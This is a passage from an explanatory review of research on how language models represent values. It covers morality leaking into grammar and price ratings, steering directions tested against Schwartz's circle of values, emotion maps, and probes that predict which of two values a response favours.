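| Kidney donation, no errors | (4, 3) | 4 | 4.8 |
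| Kidney donation, many errors | (4, −3) | 4 | 0 |
| Abandoned children, no errors | (−4, 3) | −4 | 0 |
| Abandoned children, many errors | (−4, −3) | −4 | −4.8 |

The well-formed sentence about the children gets the same grammar reading as the garbled one about the kidney. Across the four sentences, the two readings correlate at 0.71, although the cosine between the directions is 0.6. The correlation is higher because these sentences differ more in morality than in grammar. In general, the correlation between readings over a set of sentences equals the cosine between the two directions, computed using their activations' covariance as the inner product. Even directions at right angles can give correlated readings, so the correlation depends on the sentences as well as the model.

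### Morality in the grammar scores

A grammar score should follow the human grammar ratings and ignore the human morality ratings. For several models it didn't:

| Source of the grammar score | Correlation with human morality ratings | Correlation with human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ratings | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ratings | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Small 24B, ratings | 0.13 | 0.92 |
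| GPT-5.4, ratings | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Google embeddings | 0.59 | −0.09 |

Qwen2.5 7B's own ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. Morality influenced the grammar ratings, not the reverse. In nearly every model, the morality ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97 or higher and were no more related to grammar than people's were.

The activations of Qwen2.5 7B are consistent with its ratings. The moral and grammar readings correlated most strongly in layer 21 of 28, at 0.75. In that layer, the grammar reading depended on both the errors and the morality of the action, while the moral reading depended only on morality. Choosing the layer with the highest correlation overstates the result. The 68 sentences also contain only 17 actions, so any oddity in an action would affect four sentences.

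Cho and colleagues tested two other explanations for the mixture in the ratings. One is that both crimes and grammatical errors make a sentence improbable. They adjusted for each sentence's probability under Qwen2.5 7B, and the correlation between the model's ratings stayed at 0.49. The other is that the model responds to unpleasantness. They wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from the first warm day after winter to a rotting rat behind a cupboard, and added errors as before. In all 11 models that showed the mixture, pleasantness correlated less with the grammar ratings than morality had, and its correlation was significant in only one. So something closer to moral content seems to explain the mixture with grammar.

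The embedding results are much harder to interpret. In OpenAI's model, the moral and grammar readings of the 68 sentences correlated at 0.80, the highest figure for grammar in the study. But the grammar reading barely responded to grammar, so it isn't really a grammar judgement with some morality mixed in. A simpler explanation is that each direction probably contains a good deal of general approval, since the phrases used to define them are either praise ("well written" and "morally upstanding") or criticism ("poorly written" and "without honor"). The two directions themselves correlated at 0.58.

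As a control, Cho and colleagues used a direction for how physical a movement is, which correlated at only 0.04 with either of the others. But physicality isn't a kind of praise, so this control can't rule out general approval as an explanation. A direction from "delicious" and "disgusting" would be a better test. It is also useful for a search embedding model to ignore grammatical errors, since a query with "they was" should find the same pages as one with "they were".

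This objection applies less to the activations. "I goes to the store everyday" is no less pleasant than the correct version, so the contrast that defines the grammar direction contains little praise or criticism. The moral direction certainly contains some, but shared tone can't easily explain why the two directions overlap.

### Morality in the economic scores

The ratings often mixed morality and economic value more strongly. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with its morality ratings but only 0.30 with the logarithm of price. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation was 0.89 with morality ratings and almost zero (0.03) with price.

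Some of these models may have misunderstood the prompt, which asks them to "rate the sentence" in terms of the value of the object in it. A model could easily take that as a request to judge the whole sentence. After Cho and colleagues added a definition of economic value as the object's market price, independent of moral or emotional connotations, the correlation in OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 0.89 to 0.01. Only five of the 19 models that had shown a significant mixture still did.

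Similar definitions had less effect on grammar, where the mixture stayed significant in six of 11 models. Having models reason step by step before answering removed the mixture in all 11 models for grammar and in 15 of the 19 for economic value. Adding worked examples instead often made it worse. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's correlation for grammar rose from 0.48 under the standard prompt to 0.72, perhaps partly because the two examples with high grammar scores describe children playing happily and a girl who finishes her homework.

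Pleasantness is also a stronger alternative explanation here. In morally neutral scenes, it correlated with Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings at 0.85, which is higher than morality's correlation with them in the original scenes. Cho and colleagues then wrote scenes in which good deeds happen on bad days and bad deeds on good ones. Morality still correlated with Qwen's economic ratings at 0.46 after they adjusted for pleasantness, so both probably contribute. However, the pleasantness ratings used for that adjustment came from Claude Opus 4.8, and they correlated with morality at 0.67 even in the new scenes.

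### Where the measurements disagree

Mistral-Small 24B's grammar ratings look nearly human, but Cho and colleagues report that its activations mix grammar with morality. How large the disagreement is depends on which of their tables is right. They use the F statistic, which is about 1 when a factor makes no difference and grows with its effect:

| Mistral-Small 24B | Effect of morality (F) | Effect of errors (F) |
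|---|---|---|
| Grammar ratings | 5.4 | 91.7 |
| Grammar reading in layer 17, first table | 7.0 | 52.8 |
| Grammar reading in layer 17, second table | 21.2 | 0.3 |

The first table shows much the same pattern in the activations as in the ratings, with a large effect of errors and a small effect of morality. In the second, the grammar direction responds to morality but not to errors, which would differ sharply from the ratings. The two tables also conflict for Gemma-2 9B. Both show some influence of morality, but we can't tell from them how much of that influence disappears before the model answers.

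Qwen3 32B is a clearer example. Its grammar ratings correlated with human morality ratings at 0.04, about the same as people's own grammar ratings did. But the grammar reading from its layer 28 activations still depended significantly on morality (F = 10.4), although grammatical errors had a much larger effect (F = 69.1).

Later layers may correct the mixture in these models. Cho and colleagues suggest something similar for closed models, and the effect of step-by-step reasoning suggests that models can often separate the two when they work through the question. Alternatively, the rating may never have used this direction. Their formula takes the activation from the sentence alone, whereas the model produces the rating after explicit instructions to count errors. A model could encode a general impression of a sentence while processing it and identify the errors only when prompted. A researcher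 could test these two explanations by recording the activations with the rating prompt included and following the mixture through the layers up to the token before the answer.

The economic readings differ from the ratings even in direction. In an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and economic readings correlated at 0.37, but price had no significant effect on the economic reading there (p = 0.066). In layer 17 the correlation was −0.80, and Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small also had negative correlations in their middle layers. If the layer 17 reading determined the ratings, the kidney donor's sentence would get a low economic rating, but Qwen's ratings went in the opposite direction. A researcher with only the activations would have to choose a layer, and the strongest one predicts the wrong sign.

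OpenAI's ratings and embeddings also differ. GPT-3.5's economic ratings correlated with its morality ratings at 0.46, but the corresponding readings in OpenAI's embeddings correlated at −0.06. Google's models show the reverse pattern, with the embedding readings correlated at 0.62 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings at −0.01. Later correction could explain Google's result but not OpenAI's, where the mixture appears only in the ratings.

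The most likely reason is that an embedding model is a different model from the chatbot its maker sells. Even if the two began from the same weights, training one to place similar texts close together would change what its vectors represent. The adjective-based economic directions were also poor measures of price, with correlations of 0.27 for OpenAI and −0.13 for Google. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may not match any layer of a chat model. They still take the results as a sign that closed models may contain a hidden mixture, but the embeddings are weak evidence for that.

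Post-training can also change the relationship. Cho and colleagues found the mixture in the activations of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so pretraining alone can produce it. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. But in layer 21 of Mistral-Small, the correlation between the moral and grammar readings differed by 1.07 between the versions. A gap larger than 1 means the correlations have opposite signs, so one version links good deeds with good grammar and the other with bad grammar.

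### What ablation adds

The match between Qwen2.5 7B's ratings and its activations is only a correlation. The model could compute its grammar ratings from other information that correlates with morality, so Cho and colleagues changed the activations along the moral direction.

They first tried ordinary ablation, which sets the reading to zero, but it had no reliable effect even on the morality ratings. They then subtracted twice as much:

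x′ = x − 2(d̂ · x)d̂.

This reverses the moral reading, so a reading of −4 becomes 4. They applied it in one layer at a time while the model rated sentences. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's morality ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68, so the direction influences moral judgements. The reversal also brought the grammar ratings closer to the human ones, and at the best layer it raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small gave similar results.

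This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other two judgements, since damage to the models would more likely have made all their ratings worse. The change had no effect on the models' ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of different kinds of weather. However, a prompt about the size of a horse contains little moral information to reverse. A stricter control would reverse the activations along another direction along which the 68 sentences differ just as much, such as how formal they are.

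It is odd that the doubled version worked and ordinary ablation failed. If the mixture were as simple as in the invented example above, the opposite should have happened. In that example, ordinary ablation correctly gives both error-free sentences a grammar reading of 2.4 and both garbled ones −2.4. The doubled version turns (−4, 3) into (4, 3) and (4, 3) into (−4, 3), so it only swaps which sentence gets the unfair score and makes the readings no more accurate overall.

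Cho and colleagues don't know why the doubled version was needed, but they suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly. That would fit the result, because if half of the moral signal lies along the measured direction and half elsewhere, reversing the first half cancels the second. The improvement would then come from balancing two errors, and the right amount to subtract could differ from model to model. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that ablation "repaired" the conflation, but it also makes the moral judgements worse. In the 2026 version, they advise against suppressing morality as a solution.

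### Newer and larger models

Claude Opus 4.8, which Cho and colleagues used as a judge for some of the controls, was the newest model whose ratings they compared with people's. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.98 for morality and 0.97 for grammar, and they showed no mixture. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about as good as people at keeping grammar apart from morality, and their economic ratings correlated with morality at 0.03 and 0.00. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4, still mixed moral and economic value, with a correlation of 0.46. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

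Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the number of parameters had almost no correlation with how much the models in the study mixed morality with grammar (0.03) or with economic value (−0.08). Qwen2.5 72B mixed morality with both, while GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model less than a third of its size, mixed it with neither. Models from the same family tended to give similar results, which suggests that the differences may come from how developers train them.

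All of these tests measured ratings. A model that marks down a confession's grammar might still correct the errors in it as carefully as those in a thank-you letter, and Cho and colleagues leave testing such behaviour to future work.

It is also unclear whether newer models have stopped mixing the kinds of good or still mix them and correct for it before they answer. Cho and colleagues measured activations only in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger GPT-OSS 120B would be a useful model to examine next, because its ratings show no mixture and its weights are public.

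## Testing activations against Schwartz's circle of human values

Grammar and morality should be unrelated, which gives researchers one correlation to check. Psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts a relationship for every pair in a list of 20 values. It arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) turned the circle into a table of expected cosines and compared it with directions they found in language models.

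### How Schwartz arranges values

Schwartz placed two values close together if a person can easily pursue both in one decision. Defying authority, for example, fits with self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. The original 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower ones. The circle runs from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power, then through security, tradition, conformity and humility. Benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) come next, and universalism is beside self-direction.

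They tested this order on 6,059 people in ten countries. Participants read 57 short portraits, each describing someone's goals, and rated how similar that person was to them. Multidimensional scaling then placed two portraits close together on a map if people who identified with one also tended to identify with the other. The maps mostly followed the predicted order, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples.

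### Turning the circle into cosines

Abootorabi and colleagues use 20 values, the 19 above plus "universalism: objectivity", which other researchers added later. They space the values evenly, 18 degrees apart. For two values that are k steps apart by the shorter way round,

expected cosine = cos(k × 18°).

| Steps apart | Example | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | achievement and power: dominance | 0.95 |
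| 3 | stimulation and power: dominance | 0.59 |
| 5 | hedonism and security: personal | 0 |
| 10 | self-direction: thought and tradition | −1 |

To find a direction for each value, they built a dataset of about 26,000 examples. Each example has a question and two answers, one that expresses the value and one meant to be neutral. Nearly all come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers labelled with values. An argument's conclusion became the question, its supporting premise became the value-aligned answer, and a language model wrote the neutral answer. For each value, they sampled 200 examples and recorded activations in the layer that best separated the two kinds of answer.

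They then subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, which removes whatever the directions share. This is a sensible precaution because people wrote most of the value-aligned answers and a model wrote the neutral ones, so every direction may contain some difference between human and generated text.

Centring also changes what a negative cosine means, because the two values are then opposed only relative to the average over all the values. Suppose the directions for two values are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. If the average is (2, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Steering with either original direction could still push the model towards both values.

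The table of cosines between the centred directions covers 190 distinct pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well these cosines fit the theory.

### Seven ways of finding the directions

Four of the seven methods start from the contrast between the activations for the two answers. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the difference between the mean activations for each answer. Sparse activation steering (SAS) takes a similar contrast after a sparse autoencoder has rewritten each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the CAA direction, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path. The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, choose a vector to make the value-aligned answer more likely.

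These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often the steered base model picked the value-aligned answer from the two:

| Method | Based on | Fit to theory, base model | Fit to theory, instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | contrast | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | contrast | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | contrast | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
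| ODESteer | contrast | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | output | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | output | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | output | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| Unsteered activations | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

OPT steers the model about as well as SAS, but its directions hardly follow the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues argue convincingly that this happens because optimisation can produce any vector that flips the answer, including one that has little to do with how the model normally represents the value. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector represents the value it is named after.

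However, the steering gains are similar only in Qwen. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three output-based methods gained 6 to 7.5 points, while CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gained 17.6 to 19.9. ODESteer gained only 6.6 points there but still had a fit of 0.31.

The fit improved with size within a model family. With CAA, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Comparisons between families are less reliable, because Abootorabi and colleagues report two figures for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 in their comparison of models and 0.50 in their comparison of methods, without explaining the difference. Whatever caused it could easily account for a gap of 0.1 between two models.

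### How surprising a fit of 0.51 is

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the fit of 0.51. The standard test they used treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. They aren't independent, because the pairs are formed from only 20 directions, each of which appears in 19 pairs. Poor examples for hedonism, for instance, would distort all 19 of its cosines.

A better test would shuffle the 20 labels around the circle many times and count how often a random order fits as well as Schwartz's. Every value on an evenly spaced circle has the same set of distances to the others, so even without the data we can tell that the standard deviation of the correlation across all shuffles is at most 1/√170, or 0.077. The standard test assumes 0.073, so the dependence has little effect on the spread here. A fit of 0.51 is at least 6.6 standard deviations above zero. Whatever the shape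 of the distribution, at most about 2% of random orders could fit as well, and the true share is probably far smaller. For the instruction-tuned model's fit of 0.33, the corresponding limit is about 5%. The exact figure of 10⁻¹³ is unreliable, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the best result.

But a random order is a weak baseline, because a model could beat it by only distinguishing one half of the circle from the other, for instance values about personal growth from values about self-protection. If every pair within a half were more similar than every pair across the halves, and the order were otherwise random, the expected rank correlation would be 0.48. If the model only grouped the values into four blocks of five neighbours, with no order within or between blocks, the expected correlation would be 0.43.

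A fit of 0.51 is therefore only slightly better than a single two-way split would produce. Abootorabi and colleagues show two-dimensional maps in which the SAS directions look roughly circular, which is some evidence of finer structure. A stronger test would measure whether the values within each half follow the predicted order.

### Spacing, order and shared labels

Schwartz and colleagues warn that the values may be unevenly spaced around the circle, and that values drawn opposite each other aren't necessarily the ones that conflict most. They compare the circle to the continuum of colours, which people can divide in many ways. In the table of expected cosines, universalism takes up 72 degrees and stimulation 18 because researchers have named four kinds of universalism and one kind of stimulation. A rank correlation doesn't avoid this problem, since the spacing also determines the expected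 ranking of the pairs.

The order of the values is uncertain too. If we put the 19 values on an evenly spaced circle in the order that Schwartz and colleagues found in people's answers, the expected cosines correlate with those of the theoretical order at only about 0.8. A model that matched the human data perfectly would therefore score well below 1 against the theoretical order. Checking which order the models fit better would be useful, because a better fit to the theoretical order could mean that they learned it partly from texts about Schwartz's theory.

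A more serious problem is that one argument can have several labels. The collection's 9,324 arguments supplied about 25,500 examples, so each argument appears under nearly three values on average. If crowdworkers often label the same argument as both benevolence and universalism, the directions for these two values will come partly from the same arguments and will be similar because of how people labelled the data.

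Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with as many single-label examples as they could find, about half of the total. For the base version of Qwen, the fit of SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and that of CAA from 0.46 to 0.32. They argue that changing the examples explains part of the drop, because the fit of the unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But shared labels would have raised the fit of those activations too, since they come from the same examples. The fit of SAS fell less with other changes, to 0.45 with 200 fresh examples per value and to 0.44 with every question and answer paraphrased, so particular wordings can't explain much of the result.

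A direct control would compare the cosines with how often each pair of labels occurs together. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) includes a similar control for software that detects values in sentences. The paper tested the same procedure with Schwartz's order, a random order and an arrangement based on which labels occur together. Schwartz's order made the predicted sets of values more consistent with the theory than either alternative did, but it didn't make the labels noticeably more accurate. Abootorabi and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run a similar comparison on the steering directions.

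### A second theory of morality

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested Moral Foundations Theory, which groups six moral foundations into two families. Care and equality are in one family, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity are in the other. The theory doesn't specify angles between the foundations, so the researchers measured how much higher the average cosine was within families than between them.

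The difference was between 0.04 and 0.10 for contrast-based methods in Qwen and Llama, and between −0.03 and 0.03 for output-based methods. These examples came from Reddit comments that at least three trained annotators had all assigned to the same single foundation, so overlapping labels can't explain the difference.

Still, six foundations are too few for a strong test. Six items can be divided into a pair and a group of four in only 15 ways, so even if the theory's division gave the largest difference, a random division would match it one time in 15, or about 7%. The results show that the two kinds of method differ on a second set of texts, but they can offer only weak support for the theory.

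### What happens to the other values

If the directions follow the circle, steering towards one value should also favour its neighbours. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of values, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards the first value and measured the change in how often it picked the answer aligned with the second. Some directions strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to shift, so they subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average change in each value. They then checked whether the remaining effects were positive for neighbours and negative for opposites.

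Contrast-based methods followed this pattern much better than output-based ones. One score measures how steadily the average effect falls as distance round the circle grows, with 1 for a perfect ordering. On Qwen, the contrast-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the output-based ones 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the contrast-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the output-based ones scored below zero. These results are useful behavioural evidence because they come from the models' choices rather than from cosines.

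Abootorabi and colleagues describe steering as suppressing the opposing values, but their calculation can't establish that because it subtracts the average change. Suppose steering towards self-direction raises choices aligned with stimulation by 10 points and those aligned with conformity by 2, when the average rise is 6. After the subtraction, the effects are +4 and −4, so conformity seems to have been suppressed even though the model chose it more often than before. We would need the changes before the subtraction to find out whether steering reduces a value.

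They also argue that the fit to the circle predicts these effects better than the steering gain does. Across seven methods and two models, the rank correlation with one measure of transfer was 0.84 for the fit and 0.78 for the steering gain. With 14 data points, such a small difference is weak evidence. The gap was larger, 0.18, on a measure that uses only the ordering of the effects.

Some of the transfer also follows from the geometry. If two directions have a high cosine similarity, adding one to an activation adds much of the other. The experiment shows that this overlap affects the model's choices, which matters to anyone who steers a model. It doesn't show which values the model would favour without steering.

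### Knowing about values and having them

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that Schwartz distinguishes the structure of values (the circle) from value hierarchies (the priorities of particular people). A monk and a gambler can have very different priorities even if the same circle describes which of their goals conflict. Finding the circle in a model would therefore not show which values the model ranks highest.

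The human and model circles also come from different kinds of data. Schwartz and colleagues measured which values tend to matter to the same people, while Abootorabi and colleagues measured which values have similar directions inside a single model when it processes arguments that express them. Those directions could match the human circle just because they encode what the arguments are about, so even the sales assistant that lies about warranties could match it perfectly.

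Some evidence suggests that value directions capture more than words. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on abstract descriptions of ten values (not Schwartz's ten), including curiosity, equality and discipline. GPT-4o scored every word of the descriptions from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The researchers then applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to explanations of decisions. In all six models, the probes scored texts about their own value higher than texts about the others. One example of curiosity never uses the word "curiosity"; it describes children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it.

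Zhang and colleagues also steered the models along the probe directions. This changed the models' judgements of whether an event related to a value, and which of two actions they chose, but had no significant effect on their judgements of the abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about most of the descriptions, so steering had little room to change their answers. The researchers had removed nearly certain cases from the events and decisions, and would need to do the same for the descriptions before comparing the results.

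So these directions help represent values in new situations and can influence choices, but the model may still have no preference of its own for curious actions.

### Whether the geometry comes from text or assistant training

The base model's better fit suggests that the structure comes mainly from learning to predict text. The fit was worse after instruction tuning for all seven methods and for the unsteered activations. These measurements share the same data and compare only one pair of models, so they amount to a single finding.

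Assistant training doesn't remove the circle entirely. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for values the model expresses on its own with directions for values it is prompted to express. The shared components, one for each of Schwartz's ten original values, formed groups that matched the theory, and two axes accounted for 72.5% of the variation among these components. The parts of the directions that differed showed no circle.

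Studies of emotions look more closely at how much structure a model can get from text. Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that the arrangement of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles a map from psychology, with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma-2-27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, and Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over each story, starting from the 50th token.

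The main axis in Gemma correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. A second axis correlated with ratings of excitement at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched either of Gemma's correlations. The second axis appeared only with the full list of emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. The comparison shows that a model can have a human-like map of emotions without being an assistant, but it can't isolate the effect of assistant training because Gemma and Claude differ in many other ways.

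Hollowell then ran a control that the study of Schwartz's circle lacks. It replaced each story's activations with the average of its tokens' fixed input vectors, before any layer had processed them. These averages ignore word order, but their main axis still correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. The correlation with excitement was only 0.18, so most of the excitement axis must come from processing in Gemma's layers. Much of the pleasantness axis could come from which words appear in which stories. The same could be true of the value circle, since arguments about tradition and self-direction use different words. Applying this control to the value examples would show how much of the 0.51 depends on more than vocabulary.

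An experiment with legal principles seems to suggest the opposite. A researcher gave several open models the facts of landmark US Supreme Court cases and asked how the court should rule. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored how much each of five principles, such as free expression and due process, had shaped the real opinions. The researcher fitted linear probes to predict these scores from the activation at the prompt's last token. In every model family except Qwen2.5-32B, the probes for the instruction-tuned model beat more than 99% of probes fitted to shuffled scores. Probes for the base models didn't consistently beat those fitted to shuffled scores.

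The two results may be compatible, because the experiments read different tokens. Hollowell averaged activations over the text of a story, where a base model has to follow the content to predict the next word. The legal probes used the last token of a question, where combining the relevant principles would help an instruction-tuned model write its answer. Most of the base models responded incoherently, so they may have represented the case without gathering that information at the last token. With only 49 cases and thousands of entries in each activation, the probes could also easily miss a weak signal.

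Being able to read a principle from the activations also didn't give the researcher much control over it. Adding a principle's direction in Gemma-2-27B made the principle appear in 11 of 25 opinions that had left it out, but made it less prominent in 4. Subtracting the direction removed the principle from 5 opinions and made it more prominent in 7.

We also can't assume that a lower fit to Schwartz's circle means a model's values are worse. Instruction tuning changes weights throughout the layers, and it could change how a model groups values for good reasons. For instance, an assistant may learn to treat obedience to rules and concern for strangers as parts of the same job, though they are some distance apart on the circle. To find out what training changes, researchers would need to run base and instruction-tuned versions from several model families on the same texts and compare activations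 at the same tokens. They would also need to measure which values each version favours without steering.

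## Predicting which of two values a response will favour

Schwartz's circle describes which goals tend to conflict, but it doesn't predict which goal a model will serve when a request brings two into conflict. A model asked how to remove a wasp nest without a professional, for example, might give full instructions or warn the user to leave it alone. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) try to use a model's activations to predict which of the two values its response will favour. The title refers to model constitutions, in which developers set out how a model should behave and which value should take priority when two conflict.

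Fitting a separate probe for each pair of values would require labelled responses for every pair, and ten values form 45 pairs. Che and Wu ask whether the pairs have enough in common that labels for some can be used to predict which value a response will favour in the others.

They build on *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model's priorities using only its outputs. The paper draws these priorities as a graph, with an arrow between two values if the outputs favour one over the other in a given context. The arrows can change with the context, and they can form a loop.

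### From pairs of values to one axis

For each pair of values i and j for which they have labelled responses, Che and Wu first fit a linear probe that predicts how strongly a response favours i over j. Scaling the probe's weights to length 1 gives a direction, wᵢⱼ.

Next, they use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main axes of a set of vectors, to get the axis that best accounts for all these directions together. This axis, a, also has length 1.

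Finally, they give each value a single number, its loading λ. The dot product a·wᵢⱼ measures how closely a pair's direction lines up with the axis, and they choose the loadings so that the differences between them match these dot products as well as possible:

minimise Σ (a·wᵢⱼ − (λᵢ − λⱼ))².

Only the differences matter, so they make the loadings add up to zero. For a new activation h, with its entries rescaled to a common mean and spread, the priority margin is

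mᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ)(a·h).

A larger margin predicts that the response favours value i. The method allows several axes, but Che and Wu mostly use one because adding a second changed the AUROC by at most 0.017 in their tests.

Suppose the direction for honesty over wellbeing is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for wellbeing over autonomy is (0.8, −0.6). The axis that best fits both is (1, 0), and each direction has a dot product of 0.8 with it. Loadings of 0.8 for honesty, 0 for wellbeing and −0.8 for autonomy reproduce both numbers exactly. Nobody has labelled any responses that trade honesty against autonomy, but the loadings still give a margin for that pair:

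| Pair | Difference in loadings | Margin for activation (2, 1) | Margin for activation (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| honesty over wellbeing | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| wellbeing over autonomy | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| honesty over autonomy (no labels) | 1.6 | 3.2 | −3.2 |

The top two margins add up to the bottom one for any activation, because the loading of the middle value cancels. The three margins therefore can't form a loop at a single activation.

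The activation (2, 1) puts honesty first and autonomy last, and (−2, 1) reverses the order. The loadings therefore determine only which values move together when the reading along the axis changes, whereas fitted utilities would give a fixed ranking. Ten values can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but with one axis the margins can produce only one ranking and its reverse. So in the example, no activation puts wellbeing first.

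The addition rule is hard to check against behaviour because each request usually puts only two values in conflict and produces its own activation. A model could favour honesty over wellbeing in one request, wellbeing over autonomy in another and autonomy over honesty in a third. This would happen if the reading were positive for the first two requests and negative for the last. Che and Wu also centre the activations separately for each pair and each instruction, so a positive margin only means that a response favours the first value more than is usual for that pair. They test whether the margins rank responses correctly, but do not claim that the resulting probabilities add up.

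### The requests and the judge

The ten values are helpfulness, autonomy, harmlessness, honesty, privacy, fairness, non-manipulation, wellbeing, transparency and compliance. Che and Wu wrote 379 requests that each put two of these values in tension without naming either, covering 16 of the 45 possible pairs. They ran the requests on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

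Some system prompts stated a priority, such as privacy over autonomy, and a second version of each reversed it. Others contained a longer constitution, and plain prompts stated no priority. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each of the two values. The outcome is the difference between the two scores, which runs from −100 to 100. For the prediction tests, Che and Wu dropped responses whose scores differed by less than 15 points, which left 81% of the judgements for the original ten pairs.

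Kimi's scores served both to fit the probes and to test them. If Kimi gives too much credit for a one-line warning at the end of an answer, the probes will learn to predict warnings and still do well on the test.

### Pairs without labels

To test a pair, Che and Wu withheld its labels from every step, including the choice of layer, and built its direction from the other pairs. They averaged the activations over the complete response and computed the AUROC separately for each version of the instruction. Otherwise, a probe could score well by detecting only the instruction, since an instruction to put privacy first makes a response that favours privacy more likely.

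The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the five models. On conflicts that involve helpfulness or autonomy, the composed directions did almost as well as probes fitted to the pair's own labels. Che and Wu left out pairs whose outcome the instruction almost determined, so each average covers only 9 to 12 pairs, and the pairs differ between models. Small differences between the models' averages therefore mean little.

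These readings come from finished responses, so they don't forecast anything. They are interesting because they transfer from one pair of values to another, but the loadings matter less to that transfer than they first appear to. With one axis, changing the size of the difference between two values' loadings multiplies every score by the same positive number. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that order, so the loadings affect the result only through which of them is larger. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loadings of honesty and privacy differed by 0.007, and the AUROC for that pair was 0.93. If the difference had been −0.007, the same activations would have given an AUROC of 0.07.

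### Before the response begins

For an early warning, Che and Wu read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Here they did use the target pair's labels, to choose the layer and to fit one coefficient, which replaces the difference in loadings. This experiment therefore tests the shared axis and not the loadings. It covers the three Qwen models and three pairs, all involving helpfulness or autonomy:

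| Basis for the prediction | AUROC before the response | AUROC after the full response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared axis | 0.79–0.88 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Words in the text | 0.68–0.70 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Which value the instruction favours | 0.69–0.72 | 0.69–0.72 |

These figures pool both versions of the instruction, so they aren't comparable with the 0.69 to 0.81 above. A predictor based only on which value the instruction favours would score 0.5 on the earlier test but scores about 0.7 here.

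The word-based classifier is a weak baseline. Before the response, it did no better than the predictor given only the instruction, so it learned almost nothing useful from the wording of the requests. A second language model that reads the prompt and guesses the outcome would be a stronger baseline. Simple facts about a conflict can also predict its outcome well without any activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied whether models follow the system prompt or the user when the two make conflicting demands. A classifier given only the type of constraint, the two styles involved and the direction of the conflict reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

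The test on plain prompts is more convincing. Che and Wu fitted the readings on prompts with an explicit priority, froze them, and applied them to requests without one. The AUROC before the response was 0.73 to 0.79, against 0.47 to 0.54 for the word-based classifier. These requests state no priority, so the axis must pick up something else about how the model will respond.

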